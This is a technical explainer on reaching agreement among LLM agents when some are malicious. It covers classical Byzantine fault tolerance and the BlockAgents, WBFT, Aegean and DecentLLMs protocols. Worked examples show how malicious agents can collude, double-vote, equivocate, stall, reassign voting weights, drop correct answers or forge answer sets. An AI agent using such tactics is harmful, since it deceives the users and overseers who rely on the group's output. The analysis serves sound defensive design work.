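# Agreement among LLM agents when some are malicious: designs with and without a leader

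## Agreement among LLM agents when some are malicious

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to decide what to write or do next. Developers often give several agents the same question so that if one invents a fact or makes a reasoning error, the others may catch it. The user wants a single reply, so the agents need a procedure for combining their answers. This procedure is much harder to design when some agents may lie, stall or collude.

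Suppose seven agents answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C. Agents 1, 2 and 3 answer C, while agent 4 mistakenly answers B and agent 5 mistakenly answers D. Agents 6 and 7 are malicious and have agreed to answer B. B and C are tied at three votes each, with one for D. The other five agents don't know who is malicious, and agent 4's answer looks the same as the malicious ones. Agents 6 and 7 could also send different votes to different agents, or send nothing and leave the others waiting.

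In some designs, such as BlockAgents and WBFT, one agent, the leader, proposes an answer and the rest vote on it. Other designs are leaderless, so no step depends on one particular agent. In DecentLLMs, for example, workers write answers in parallel and evaluators score them. Both kinds draw on a theory that computer scientists developed for ordinary machines decades before LLMs existed, but only part of it carries over to LLM agents.

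### Byzantine faults

The theory takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They have to agree on a plan, but some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while traitors may do anything. The algorithm should guarantee that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one.

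A Byzantine agent is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, including lying, staying silent and colluding. An agent that breaks down and sends nonsense is also Byzantine, but only one that deviates deliberately is called malicious. An honest agent follows the protocol, though its answers may still be wrong.

Malicious agents could enter a group in several ways. Jo and Park (2025), whose paper *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* introduced DecentLLMs, expect them mostly in open peer-to-peer networks, such as blockchain-based markets for computing power. They also mention backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that an attacker takes over while they are running, and tampering in the supply chain. In both cases the number of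 malicious agents may grow over time, which is a problem for a theory that assumes a fixed maximum.

Computer scientists want two guarantees from such a group, safety and liveness. Safety requires both agreement, meaning that no two honest agents decide differently, and validity, meaning that what they decide is acceptable. Liveness means that the group eventually decides. It is easy to guarantee safety alone by never deciding, or liveness alone by having every agent adopt the first answer it sees. Protocols differ in which results they count as valid, and this choice matters a great deal for LLM agents.

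### The one-third limit

Lamport and colleagues explained why three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, and because he can't tell the two cases apart, he has to attack in both. For the same reason, lieutenant 2 has to follow the order he hears directly. A traitorous commander can therefore make them disagree by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

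The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could each play the parts of m members of the larger group and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, and that number is enough. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm, the lieutenants relay to one another what they heard, then relay what they heard about what the others heard, and take majorities at the end. For seven generals and two traitors, this takes three stages of messages, and the last stage needs 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

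A second way to reach the same limit is more useful for understanding voting. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol that keeps identical copies of a service, such as a file system, on several machines. One machine, the leader, proposes the order in which to handle requests, and the others check the proposal and vote. If the leader stalls or contradicts itself, the group moves on to the next leader. This leader replacement is called a view change in distributed computing. A proposal passes when it has a quorum, the number of votes the rules require.

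*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) gives an argument for how large a quorum should be, which applies directly to votes. Suppose there are n agents, up to f of which are Byzantine.

1. The f Byzantine agents may never vote. A group that insists on more than n − f votes may wait forever, so liveness caps the quorum at n − f.
2. Two quorums of that size have at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members in common.
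3. The agents that did not vote may be honest and merely slow, in which case all f Byzantine agents may sit in the overlap and vote for two rival proposals at once. Safety requires at least one honest agent there as well, because an honest agent votes for only one of the two. Hence n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

The smallest group that satisfies this has n = 3f + 1 agents and a quorum of 2f + 1, and any two quorums share at least f + 1 agents.

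For the seven agents in the example, f is 2, the quorum is five and the overlap is at least three. Suppose answers C and B both come up for a vote, and C passes with the votes of agents 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Agents 6 and 7 can cheat by voting for B too. If agents 4 and 5 also vote for B, it has four votes. B still fails, because the fifth vote would have to come from agent 1, 2 or 3, and these honest agents have already voted for C.

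Without agent 5, the group has six agents, and because agents 6 and 7 are malicious, it can count on only four votes. If agents 1 and 2 favour C while agents 3 and 4 favour B, the malicious pair can send votes for C to agents 1 and 2 and votes for B to agents 3 and 4. Each honest pair then sees four votes for its own choice and treats it as decided. Raising the quorum to five would prevent this, but agents 6 and 7 could then block every decision by not voting.

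The user applies a smaller threshold, accepting a result once f + 1 agents (here three) have sent it, because at least one of them must be honest.

### What signatures and a time limit change

The two arguments depend on different weaknesses. The three generals fail to agree because one of them can lie about what another said. Unforgeable signatures prevent this, because the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders and expose a commander who signed both "attack" and "retreat". The quorum argument applies when agents can't tell whether one that has not voted is malicious or just slow. In a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time limit, an agent still silent after the limit must be faulty.

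Signatures and a known time limit on messages reduce the number of agents needed only when they are combined. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the generals could detect a missing message, but without signatures there still had to be 3f + 1 of them to tolerate f traitors. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that 3f + 1 agents are also needed with signatures if there is no time limit that the agents know and can rely on from the start. When the maximum message delay is known, their algorithms with signatures need only 2f + 1 agents, so an honest majority is enough.

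In a synchronous network, every honest agent has been heard from once the deadline has passed, so there are at least n − f honest votes against at most f Byzantine ones. The honest votes outnumber the others as long as n > 2f, so seven agents could tolerate three malicious ones instead of two. Signatures cannot raise this limit for a majority vote, because four malicious agents can sign false votes and outvote three honest ones. Lamport and colleagues did show that signed messages can reliably deliver a single general's order despite any number of traitors, but combining the opinions of many generals is a different problem. Jo and Park adopt the higher limit by assuming signatures, a synchronous network and an honest majority.

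To get the better limit, the group has to depend on the deadline. According to Lamport and colleagues, the wait has to cover the longest time an honest machine may need to produce and send its message, plus the largest possible difference between the clocks. If the deadline is too short, the group treats slow honest members as faulty. Castro and Liskov considered it dangerous for safety to depend on such a deadline, because an attacker can often delay an honest machine's messages more easily than take the machine over. Their protocol needs timing only for liveness.

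LLM agents spend most of the time needed to produce a message on the model call. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 side by side. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the fastest model took 1.3 seconds per round (one attempt by the group to reach a decision) and the slowest took 15.2. On competition mathematics, the figures were 5.8 and 370.6 seconds. The slowest model was not always the same one, so the operator could not solve the problem by leaving one out. A deadline that gives honest agents enough time for hard questions may therefore have to exceed six minutes, and one malicious agent that sends nothing can make all the others wait until it expires.

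### What changes with language models

The quorum argument still holds for LLM agents because it is about votes, and ordinary program code around the model can ensure that an honest agent casts only one per round. Using LLMs does, however, cause problems with what the votes mean.

Lamport and colleagues stated that majority voting makes a system reliable only if all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Castro and Liskov also required their machines to be deterministic. An LLM normally picks each next word partly at random, so even a single model can answer the same question differently each time, and agents built on different models will differ more.

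On Castro and Liskov's machines, a user can accept a result after three equal replies, because at least one comes from an honest machine and all honest machines compute the same result. In the example with seven agents, three reply B and three reply C, so the user accepts B if its replies arrive first. An honest agent did give this answer, as the rule guarantees, but that agent, agent 4, was wrong. With free-form answers, three identical replies might never arrive.

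A wrong answer does not show that an agent is malicious. In tests by Ruan and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the small model Llama 3.1-8B initially got 43% of the questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 62%. Honest agents with this accuracy are wrong so often that a group which expelled agents for wrong answers would soon have none left. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that an agent cannot tell from its neighbours' messages which neighbours are trustworthy and which are Byzantine.

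Honest agents can also make the same mistake. Castro and Liskov warned that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated, and that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs in all copies at the same time. They advised operators to run the copies in different places, with different configurations and under different administrators. Seven agents built on one model are a rather extreme case of correlation. If the model has learned something false about the question, all five honest agents may return the same wrong answer without any action by the two malicious ones.

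The classical validity conditions are too permissive to catch all bad results. *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) describes two of them. Under common validity, if all honest participants propose the same value, the group must choose it. In the example the honest agents propose C, B and D, so the condition does not apply, and the group could adopt an advertisement written by agent 6 without breaking any rule. Strong validity requires the chosen value to be one that at least one honest participant proposed. This excludes the advertisement but still allows B, C and D. Ruan and colleagues call strong validity too weak for LLM agents, since it accepts an answer even if the weakest agent in the group produced it.

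*Make Every Word Count* (2022) uses another kind, external validity, which requires the decision to pass an outside test. It suits a computer program that comes with test cases, or a proof that software can check. There is normally no such test available for a medical question or a contract summary.

### Agreeing on some answer, and agreeing on a good one

Getting honest agents to agree on an answer is easily confused with getting them to agree on a good one. Lamport and colleagues noticed the difference in 1982, but they called the requirement to avoid bad plans "hard to formalize" and did not try to define a bad plan. Instead, they used a majority vote, arguing that a few traitors can swing it only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. This argument is reasonable for choosing between attack and retreat, but it does not hold for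 a question with a right answer. Honest LLM agents tend to split on questions they find hard, and one side of the split is still wrong.

Some groups of LLM agents fail to reach agreement through conversation even when none of them is malicious. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. No number was better than any other. In every round the agents saw one another's proposals and short justifications, proposed a number again and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if, when two-thirds of the group voted to stop, the honest agents all held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. Of 600 runs without a malicious agent, 41.6% succeeded. Groups using Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and those using Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often (46.6%)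 than groups of sixteen (33.3%). Mentioning possible malicious agents in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, and runs succeeded even less often. Most failed runs ran out of rounds and very few ended on an invalid number, so the attackers harmed liveness much more than safety. These attackers were fairly weak, since each had to send the same message to every agent.

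In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) argue that this does not contradict the one-third limit, because the theorem guarantees that some algorithm reaches agreement when n ≥ 3f + 1, and an LLM instructed to cooperate is not that algorithm. They ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents on a small Llama model. With two malicious agents added, well inside the limit, the group agreed in one run out of ten at their standard setting for randomness, and with four it agreed in three out of ten. They then added a classical filter, in which plain code removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. Agreement rose to ten out of ten in both cases. Ten runs is a small sample, and the malicious agents were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the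 range of the honest numbers could get past it.

Both studies used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so their success rates may not carry over to more capable models. The case for putting the agreement rule in code seems stronger, because code does not depend on how well a model follows instructions. But the filter works by ordering numbers and discarding the highest and lowest, so written answers would have to be scored before it could be applied to them.

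For the harder task, Ruan and colleagues have proposed that the group's output must be at least as good as the best answer that some majority of the agents produced individually. Quality is defined by a function that assigns every answer its true quality and that no agent can consult. In one of their examples, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem about a sequence of prime numbers. An immediate vote would return 17, but after reading one another's reasoning, the two mistaken agents switch to the correct answer, 13. The guarantee assumes that agents who read a better answer will recognise it and improve their own to match, and it covers only failures in which agents stop responding. A malicious agent can write a persuasive argument for 17, and if the group votes on the answers or scores them, it can also vote or score dishonestly.

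## Designs in which one agent leads

A leader gives the group a single proposal to vote on and reduces the number of messages needed. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the machines send their votes to one another, so the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. If the members instead send their votes only to the leader, which counts them and announces the result, the number grows in proportion to the group's size. The members then depend on the leader for most of what they know about one another.

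BlockAgents, WBFT and Aegean are protocols in which one LLM agent leads. They differ mainly in how an agent becomes the leader and how much the other agents can check.

### BlockAgents

BlockAgents, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the oldest of the three. It keeps its results on a blockchain, a shared record to which a group adds entries in batches called blocks, and in which later tampering is easy to detect. As Jo and Park describe the protocol, a question goes through these steps:

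1. Workers write answers and submit them.
2. Evaluators assess the answers. Each evaluator tries to build a block that contains its assessments and the corresponding rewards.
3. The first evaluator to build and broadcast a valid block becomes the leader.
4. The other evaluators debate the block over several rounds and vote on it. If a majority approves, the block joins the chain.
5. If the leader has no majority after a fixed number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

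The race in step 3 may favour malicious evaluators, because an honest evaluator has to call a model to assess the answers, whereas a malicious one can invent scores and broadcast them at once. Invented scores would get through if a block only needs the right format to be valid. To check the scores themselves, the other evaluators would have to make model calls of their own. Winning the race is not enough to get the block accepted, but the attacker remains the leader until the rounds run out.

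A bare majority is also a low threshold. If two of seven evaluators are malicious, both can vote for each of two rival blocks, and each block then needs only two honest votes to reach a majority of four. The honest evaluators can prevent this by comparing signed votes before a deadline, so the protocol's safety depends on a synchronous network.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, report that BlockAgents limits the effect of poisoning attacks, which feed corrupted data to a model, on accuracy to less than 3%, and the success rate of backdoor attacks to below 5%. However, they describe BlockAgents as a way to protect LLM training, which does not fit Jo and Park's account of agents that answer questions together. Neither figure measures delay, the harm from bad leaders that most concerns Jo and Park.

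### WBFT

Luo and colleagues designed WBFT (weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) for networks of models from different companies. They object to giving every model an equal vote, because some models write better answers than others and some may be malicious. WBFT therefore gives each agent a voting weight. The weight that agent i, as leader, assigns to agent j is

W = αA + βB, with α + β = 1.

A is agent j's share of all the quality scores that agent i has given, and B is agent j's share of all the trust scores. If α and β are both 0.5, an agent with an A of 20% and a B of 10% has 15% of the vote. The agents' weights add up to one.

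A clustering algorithm groups the agents by trust score and message delay and chooses one core agent for each cluster. Only the core agents vote, and they pass the result on to the other agents in their clusters.

The vote has two phases. In the prepare phase:

1. The leader writes an answer, encrypts it together with the user's question and sends it to the other agents, the followers.
2. Each follower writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes 0 if it considers its own answer better, and 1 otherwise. It sends the vote and its answer back to the leader.
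3. The leader adds its own weight to the weights of the followers that voted 1. If the total exceeds two-thirds, it produces a proof of the vote. Otherwise the attempt ends.

In the commit phase, the leader sends the proof to the followers, which check it and confirm. Once the confirmations also reach two-thirds of the weight, the leader adds the answer to its own chain. The other agents keep copies of this chain.

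Weights can change the outcome for the group of seven from the introduction. Suppose agent 1 leads and proposes the correct answer, C. Agents 2 and 3 approve it because their own answers are no better. Agents 4 and 5 reject it by mistake, and the malicious agents 6 and 7 reject it on purpose. With equal weights, C gets three of the seven votes, or 43%, and fails. If the first three agents have each earned a weight of 0.24, C gets 72% and passes.

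This works only if honest followers judge their own answers fairly, and an overconfident model will reject good proposals. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticises both leader-based coordination and self-reported confidence as open to manipulation. WBFT also makes little use of the answers followers send back. The leader receives every answer that a follower considers better than the leader's own, but the algorithm has no step where the leader proposes one of them instead.

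### Who leads in WBFT

Jo and Park describe WBFT as a protocol in which each round has a different leader, and if one leader turns out to be Byzantine, the next round begins with another leader's proposal. In the protocol that Luo and colleagues describe, the agent that receives the user's question leads the vote on it. If the other agents detect that this agent is malicious, the system advises the user to get an answer from an agent on a different device.

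The preprint that Luo and colleagues posted in May 2025 contains the same rule as the journal version, which appeared online that October and in the 2026 volume. Both versions mention "leader re-election" as a source of delay, but neither gives a procedure for it. The closest thing to rotation is an example, found only in the journal version, in which a fleet of self-driving cars has to agree on how to avoid an accident. The system puts the cars' proposals to a vote one at a time until one gets two-thirds of the weight. Jo and Park published their description in July 2025, before this example appeared. They may have had in mind that different questions can have different leaders, or that HotStuff, an earlier protocol to which they compare WBFT, rotates its leaders.

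WBFT is therefore better described as a protocol whose leader depends on which agent the user contacts, which leaves the user to replace a bad leader. When leaders rotate, a malicious leader makes one round fail, and the protocol then moves on automatically. In WBFT, a user who contacts agent 6 has to learn that something is wrong and then choose another agent, which could be agent 7.

### What WBFT's proofs assume

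Luo and colleagues prove that a leader's chain cannot contain two conflicting blocks. They adapt the quorum argument by weighting votes instead of counting them. Suppose there are n = 3f + 1 agents, and two conflicting blocks each receive votes with a total weight of (2f + 1)/n. The agents who voted for both blocks must then hold a weight of at least (f + 1)/n. If the Byzantine agents hold at most f/n, at least one honest agent must have voted for both.

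The argument holds only if the total weight of the Byzantine agents is limited, and limiting their number is not enough. Suppose that only agent 7 of the seven agents is malicious, which is well within the one-third limit, but that it has a weight of 0.40 while the others have 0.10 each. Agents 1, 2 and 3 vote for C, and agents 4, 5 and 6 vote for B. If agent 7 votes for both, each answer has a weight of 0.70 and passes, so agreement fails.

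A malicious leader can control the vote more easily because it sets the weights. Luo and colleagues give the leader the "prerogative" to adjust the other agents' quality and trust weights before each round, based on their performance in the previous round. If agent 6 leads, it can assign 0.40 to itself, 0.30 to agent 7 and 0.06 to each honest agent. The two malicious agents then have 70% of the vote and can approve an advertisement without any honest votes.

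The paper's design does little to prevent this. The rule that all weights add up to one does not limit any single agent's share. In the experiments, the first quality scores come from 15 volunteers who rated ten models, so no leader sets the initial scores, but leaders may change them afterwards. The clustering algorithm can exclude agents with low trust, but its trust scores are again one agent's opinion of the others. Luo and colleagues state that calculating trust is outside the scope of their study, and they draw the trust weights in their simulations from a normal distribution.

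The proof that the leader sends round could offer some protection. It is a threshold signature, a joint signature that is valid only if enough members contribute. An ordinary threshold signature shows how many members signed, but Luo and colleagues do not explain how it would reflect weights that a leader can reset each round, or how followers would know the weights. If five of the seven agents had to sign regardless of weight, agents 6 and 7 could not produce the signature alone, but the weights would no longer decide the vote.

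The journal version keeps the preprint's proofs but adds a list of threats. Malicious agents may publish harmful content, vote dishonestly, collude or refuse to take part. The list does not include a leader that misuses the weights. Fixing that problem would probably require all agents to calculate one table of weights from the same records, whereas WBFT has a separate table for each leader.

The proof of liveness also has a gap. If the leader does not receive enough votes in time, it waits longer and proposes the same answer again. Luo and colleagues give the probability of success after k attempts as 1 − (f/(3f + 1))^k. For seven agents, two of them malicious, this is about 98% after three attempts. The same agent leads every attempt, but the formula would fit a group that picks a new leader at random each time, since two-sevenths is the chance of picking a malicious one. Trying again helps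 if votes arrived late, but not if the followers have better answers or the leader is malicious. The theorem itself covers only blocks from an honest leader.

### How far the WBFT experiments test resistance to attack

What Luo and colleagues call consensus security is the probability that a proposal receives more than two-thirds of the weight. This measure counts the approval of a bad answer as a success. They estimate it as

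1 − Φ((2/3 − p) / √(npσ² + p(1 − p)/n)),

where p is the probability that an agent approves, σ is the standard deviation of the weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They conclude that success becomes more likely as the weights become more unequal. By their own formula, this is true only if p is below two-thirds. For ten agents and p = 0.9, the formula gives about 99% when all weights are equal and about 77% when their standard deviation is 0.1. It also treats an agent's weight as independent of its vote, so agents with a high weight are no more likely to vote well than the rest. That leaves out the reason for having weights in the first place. In the authors' simulations, WBFT does slightly better than the older protocols at p = 0.9, by 1.2%.

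In the driving example, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi each wrote instructions for 20 accident scenarios and voted on one another's proposals. The volunteers gave the chosen instructions an average of 92.25 points out of 100, compared with 86 to 88 for the individual models' instructions. This is some evidence that voting among models can improve answers. However, none of the four models was malicious, so the result doesn't show whether voting helps when some agents are.

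### Aegean

Ruan and colleagues gave the leader a different job in Aegean. Instead of putting its own answer to a vote, the leader collects the agents' answers and sends them round so that everyone can improve. The protocol works as follows:

1. An agent stands for election by announcing a new term, a numbered period that has at most one leader. Each agent may vote once per term, and a candidate with a majority becomes the leader. The group can also fix the first leader in advance.
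2. The leader sends out the question. The agents write answers, and the leader waits until it has answers from a majority.
3. It sends this set of answers, with the reasoning behind them, to all agents. Each agent reads the set and writes a refined answer.
4. The leader collects refined answers from a majority and checks whether it can stop. If not, it sends out the new set and step 3 begins again.

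Two settings control when the leader stops. Ruan and colleagues call them α and β, but they are unrelated to α and β in WBFT. At least α agents must give the same answer, and this answer must keep that support for β rounds in a row. Suppose both are 2 in the earlier example with the answers 17, 17 and 13. The answer 17 has enough support in the first round. If one of the mistaken agents switches to 13 in the second round, 13 takes the lead and the count starts again. The leader returns 13 if at least two agents still support it in the third round.

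On grade-school arithmetic problems, waiting for a second round raised the accuracy of a group of three models from 85% (β = 1) to about 98% (β = 2). Higher values of β took longer and didn't improve accuracy. In a group of five models working on olympiad mathematics, accuracy was close to zero when a single answer was enough to stop. It rose to about 43% when three agents had to agree, and stayed there when four or five had to.

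If the leader stops responding, the others elect a new one, and the group loses some time but keeps its progress. The new leader asks each agent for the most recent set of answers it has stored, waits for replies from a majority and continues from the latest set. Any two majorities share a member, so at least one reply contains the last set from which the old leader could have returned an answer.

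### Aegean's speed and quality

Aegean does not need to wait for slow agents. As soon as the other agents satisfy the stopping rule, it cancels the model calls that are still running and frees their memory. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a standard arrangement in which the same models discuss for up to four, five or six rounds, wait for the slowest model in every round, and then decide by majority vote. The standard arrangement's average latency was 1.2 to 20 times Aegean's.

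The factor of 20 comes from a test in which competition mathematics problems (AIME) arrived at one per second and the standard arrangement was set to six rounds. Questions queued for the models under that load, and the standard arrangement took 6,571 seconds on average, against about 325 for Aegean. With commercial models accessed over the internet, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast as the standard arrangement. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the standard arrangement's. The largest gap was on olympiad problems, where Aegean got 47% right and the standard arrangement 49.5%.

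These savings come from stopping early, and a leaderless group could use the same stopping rule if its members could count one another's answers reliably. The standard arrangement also has a central coordinator, so the experiments are not evidence that having a leader helps.

The quality guarantee is that the output is at least as good as the best answer from some majority of agents. It assumes that agents always match the best answer they read. The leader first gathers answers from a majority, so every refined answer is at least as good as the best one in that set. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so quality never falls.

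Ruan and colleagues tested this assumption by letting Llama 3.1-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-R1 read each other's work. Llama's accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on MMLU, and from 3% to 54.4% on AIME. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed, rising by one point on MMLU and from 70% to 72% on AIME. They take this as confirmation, and it does show that weak models learn from strong ones without making the strong ones much worse.

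The guarantee requires more, because the assumption has to hold every time. DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% of the AIME problems before the exchange, yet Llama got only 54.4% right after reading its solutions. So in at least 15% of cases, Llama read a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer. Quality can therefore drop from one round to the next even when all the agents are honest. The bad reasoning in this test came from a weak model making honest mistakes, and reasoning that an attacker has written to mislead could do more damage.

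### Aegean and agents that lie

A majority is enough for Aegean only because its proofs assume that no agent lies. In a group of three, one lying agent can break the guarantees without becoming the leader.

In a group of three, a lying agent can vote for both of the others in the same election. Each candidate then has two votes out of three, counting its own, and both believe they are the leader. The liar can also keep announcing new terms, because the rules require the others to give up the current leader whenever they see a higher term number. When a new leader asks for the latest set of answers, the liar can send an invented set and claim it comes from a very late round. If this reply is among the first to arrive, an honest leader has to continue from the invented set.

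Signatures would help against some of this, because an agent that signed two votes in the same term would leave evidence, and a set of answers could carry the signatures of the agents that wrote them. But a malicious agent could still sign a misleading argument for 17 and support 17 in every round. With α = 2, it needs only one honest agent to agree with it for long enough.

### What a malicious leader can do

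A leader can stall in all three protocols. In BlockAgents, it can let the debate run to the last permitted round. In WBFT, it can fail to reply, and the followers may not know that a user is waiting. The agents in Aegean replace a leader that stops responding, but a malicious one could keep sending out sets of answers and never return a result. This looks to the other agents like a difficult question on which the group has not yet agreed.

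The designs differ in how hard they make it for a leader to pass off a bad answer. In BlockAgents, a majority of the other evaluators must accept the leader's block. In WBFT, the leader needs two-thirds of the voting weight, though it may already have given that weight to its accomplices. In Aegean, the leader decides that the stopping rule is satisfied and returns the answer without a vote on it, so it could return anything.

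In WBFT, the leader sends the result to the user, so it could win a fair vote with a good answer and then send a different one. In Castro and Liskov's design, users avoid this by waiting for matching replies from f + 1 machines. The journal version of WBFT lists protection against this kind of tampering as a goal. Each agent's copy of the chain contains a hash of the approved answer, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. A user could check the answer against a second agent's copy of the hash, but Luo and colleagues do not include this step.

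Leaders can also send different messages to different agents. In WBFT, the leader encrypts its proposal separately for each follower, and the followers do not talk to one another, which reduces the number of messages. Agent 2 could receive C while agent 4 receives B, and both might approve. A joint signature can prevent this if every follower signs the exact answer it approved, because signatures on different answers do not combine. The algorithm published by Luo and colleagues encrypts the votes but does not specify what the followers sign. An Aegean leader could likewise send each agent a different set, and the protocol has no step in which agents compare what they received. In BlockAgents, the evaluators debate, so they might notice that they are discussing different blocks.

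The leader's control over what the other agents see may be the hardest power to police. WBFT's followers compare the leader's answer with their own, and in the algorithm they send their answers only to the leader. A follower with a poor answer may therefore approve a mediocre proposal without learning that another follower had a better one.

In Aegean, a malicious leader can suppress a correct answer while appearing to follow every rule. It must send out answers from a majority of the agents, which is two in a group of three. If the answers are 17, 17 and 13, and 13 is correct, the leader can send out only the two 17s. The agent that answered 13 cannot tell whether the leader dropped its answer or received it too late. The quality guarantee does not prevent this, because it requires only that the result be as good as the best answer from some majority, and the two agents that answered 17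 are a majority.

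## A worker-evaluator design without a leader

In DecentLLMs, every worker sends its answer to all the evaluators, so no leader can drop a correct answer, as one can in Aegean. Jo and Park propose DecentLLMs as an alternative to BlockAgents and WBFT. Their paper presents a protocol and experiments, but no formal proof of safety or liveness.

### From the question to the reply

The protocol has seven steps:

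1. The user sends the question to all workers.
2. Each worker calls its own model and writes an answer without consulting the other workers.
3. Each worker sends its answer to all evaluators by Byzantine reliable broadcast, a procedure that stops a sender from getting different messages accepted by different recipients.
4. Each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, from 0 to 20.
5. The evaluators send their scores to one another, again by reliable broadcast.
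6. Each evaluator combines the scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point whose summed distance to all the given points is smallest. It then picks the answer with the highest combined score.
7. Each evaluator sends its pick to the user, who accepts the answer that a majority of evaluators return.

The five criteria are whether the answer contradicts known facts, invents facts, departs from the instructions, departs from the context of the question, or contains faulty logic. On each criterion, 20 is the best score and 10 is neutral. The geometric median of these scores is a set of five numbers, and Jo and Park don't explain how they combine them into a single score. They report scores out of 100, so the evaluators presumably add the five numbers together.

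The number of workers that give the same answer has no direct effect on the result. If the seven agents from the introduction were workers, the tie between B and C would not matter. C would win if the evaluators gave one of the three C answers the highest score, and it could win even if only one worker had found it. A persuasive wrong answer from one worker could also beat six correct ones.

The evaluators also record the question, the answers, the scores and the signatures on a blockchain. Jo and Park suggest that these records could later help decide which agents should serve as workers and evaluators.

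### Why honest evaluators choose the same answer

The models are used in steps 2 and 4, and honest evaluators may disagree widely about the scores. In an example from the paper, eight honest evaluators scored the same answer anywhere from 19 to 100 points. They can leave this disagreement unresolved as long as they all hold the same table of everyone's scores, because ordinary program code then calculates the result, and the same table always gives the same result. By contrast, the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested had to reach agreement through the models' own proposals and votes, and often failed.

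If the tables differ, step 6 fails. Suppose there are two answers, X and Y, and five evaluators, the fifth of which is malicious. For simplicity, each evaluator gives a single score out of 100, so the geometric median is the ordinary median. The four honest evaluators score X at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and all four score Y at 75.

Evaluator 5 tells evaluators 1 and 2 that it gave X 100 points, and tells evaluators 3 and 4 that it gave X 0 points. Evaluators 1 and 2 calculate a median of 80 for X and choose it over Y. Evaluators 3 and 4 calculate a median of 70 for X and choose Y. The user receives two replies for each answer, so evaluator 5 can give either answer a majority by sending a third reply. If it sends nothing, neither answer has a majority.

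The evaluators also have to run exactly the same calculation. Jo and Park's prototype finds the geometric median with Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly improves an initial estimate. It stops after 1,000 repetitions, or earlier if the result is within a tolerance of 0.00001. Evaluators that start from different estimates could get slightly different results, which matters if two answers are almost tied. Fixing the starting estimate and the order of the scores in advance would avoid this.

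When answers tie exactly, each evaluator appends the hash of the most recent block to each tied answer, hashes the combined text and picks the answer with the largest result. The evaluators must agree on which block is the most recent, because an evaluator that is one block behind could pick a different answer. A malicious worker that knows the block in advance could try many wordings until one produces a large hash, but this would help it only in an exact tie.

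### What reliable broadcast guarantees

*Good-case and Bad-case Latency of Unauthenticated Byzantine Broadcast* (Abraham, Ren and Xiang, 2021) defines reliable broadcast by three properties. No two honest recipients accept different messages. If the sender is honest, all honest recipients accept its message. If one honest recipient accepts a message, every other honest recipient eventually accepts it too.

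If messages are signed and arrive within a known time limit, recipients can forward what they receive to each other and catch a sender that contradicts itself. Decentralized Thoughts' *Good-case Latency of Byzantine Broadcast* (2021), a post on a research blog, describes how the protocol Sync HotStuff does this. To apply the method to a worker's answer, each evaluator votes for the first answer it receives from that worker and forwards it to the other evaluators. It then waits for twice the maximum message delay and accepts the answer if no conflicting one has arrived.

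The wait has to be that long because the forwarded answer may take one full delay to reach the other evaluators. Until it arrives, another honest evaluator may vote for a different answer from the same worker, and the forwarded copy of that answer may take a second full delay to arrive. If no different answer has arrived by the end of the wait, no honest evaluator has voted for one.

This prevents two honest evaluators from accepting different answers, but one may still accept an answer while another accepts nothing. Suppose worker 6 sends the same answer to evaluators 1 and 2, but sends a malicious evaluator a conflicting answer with a valid signature. Just before the wait ends, the malicious evaluator shows the conflicting answer to evaluator 2. Evaluator 2 now has proof that worker 6 cheated and accepts nothing. It can warn evaluator 1, but the warning may arrive after evaluator 1 has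 accepted the first answer.

Under the third property of reliable broadcast, evaluator 2 would have to accept the answer eventually. But evaluator 2 has to start scoring at some point, and if it starts before accepting the answer, its list of answers differs from evaluator 1's. A longer deadline doesn't solve this, because the attacker can wait until just before the new deadline.

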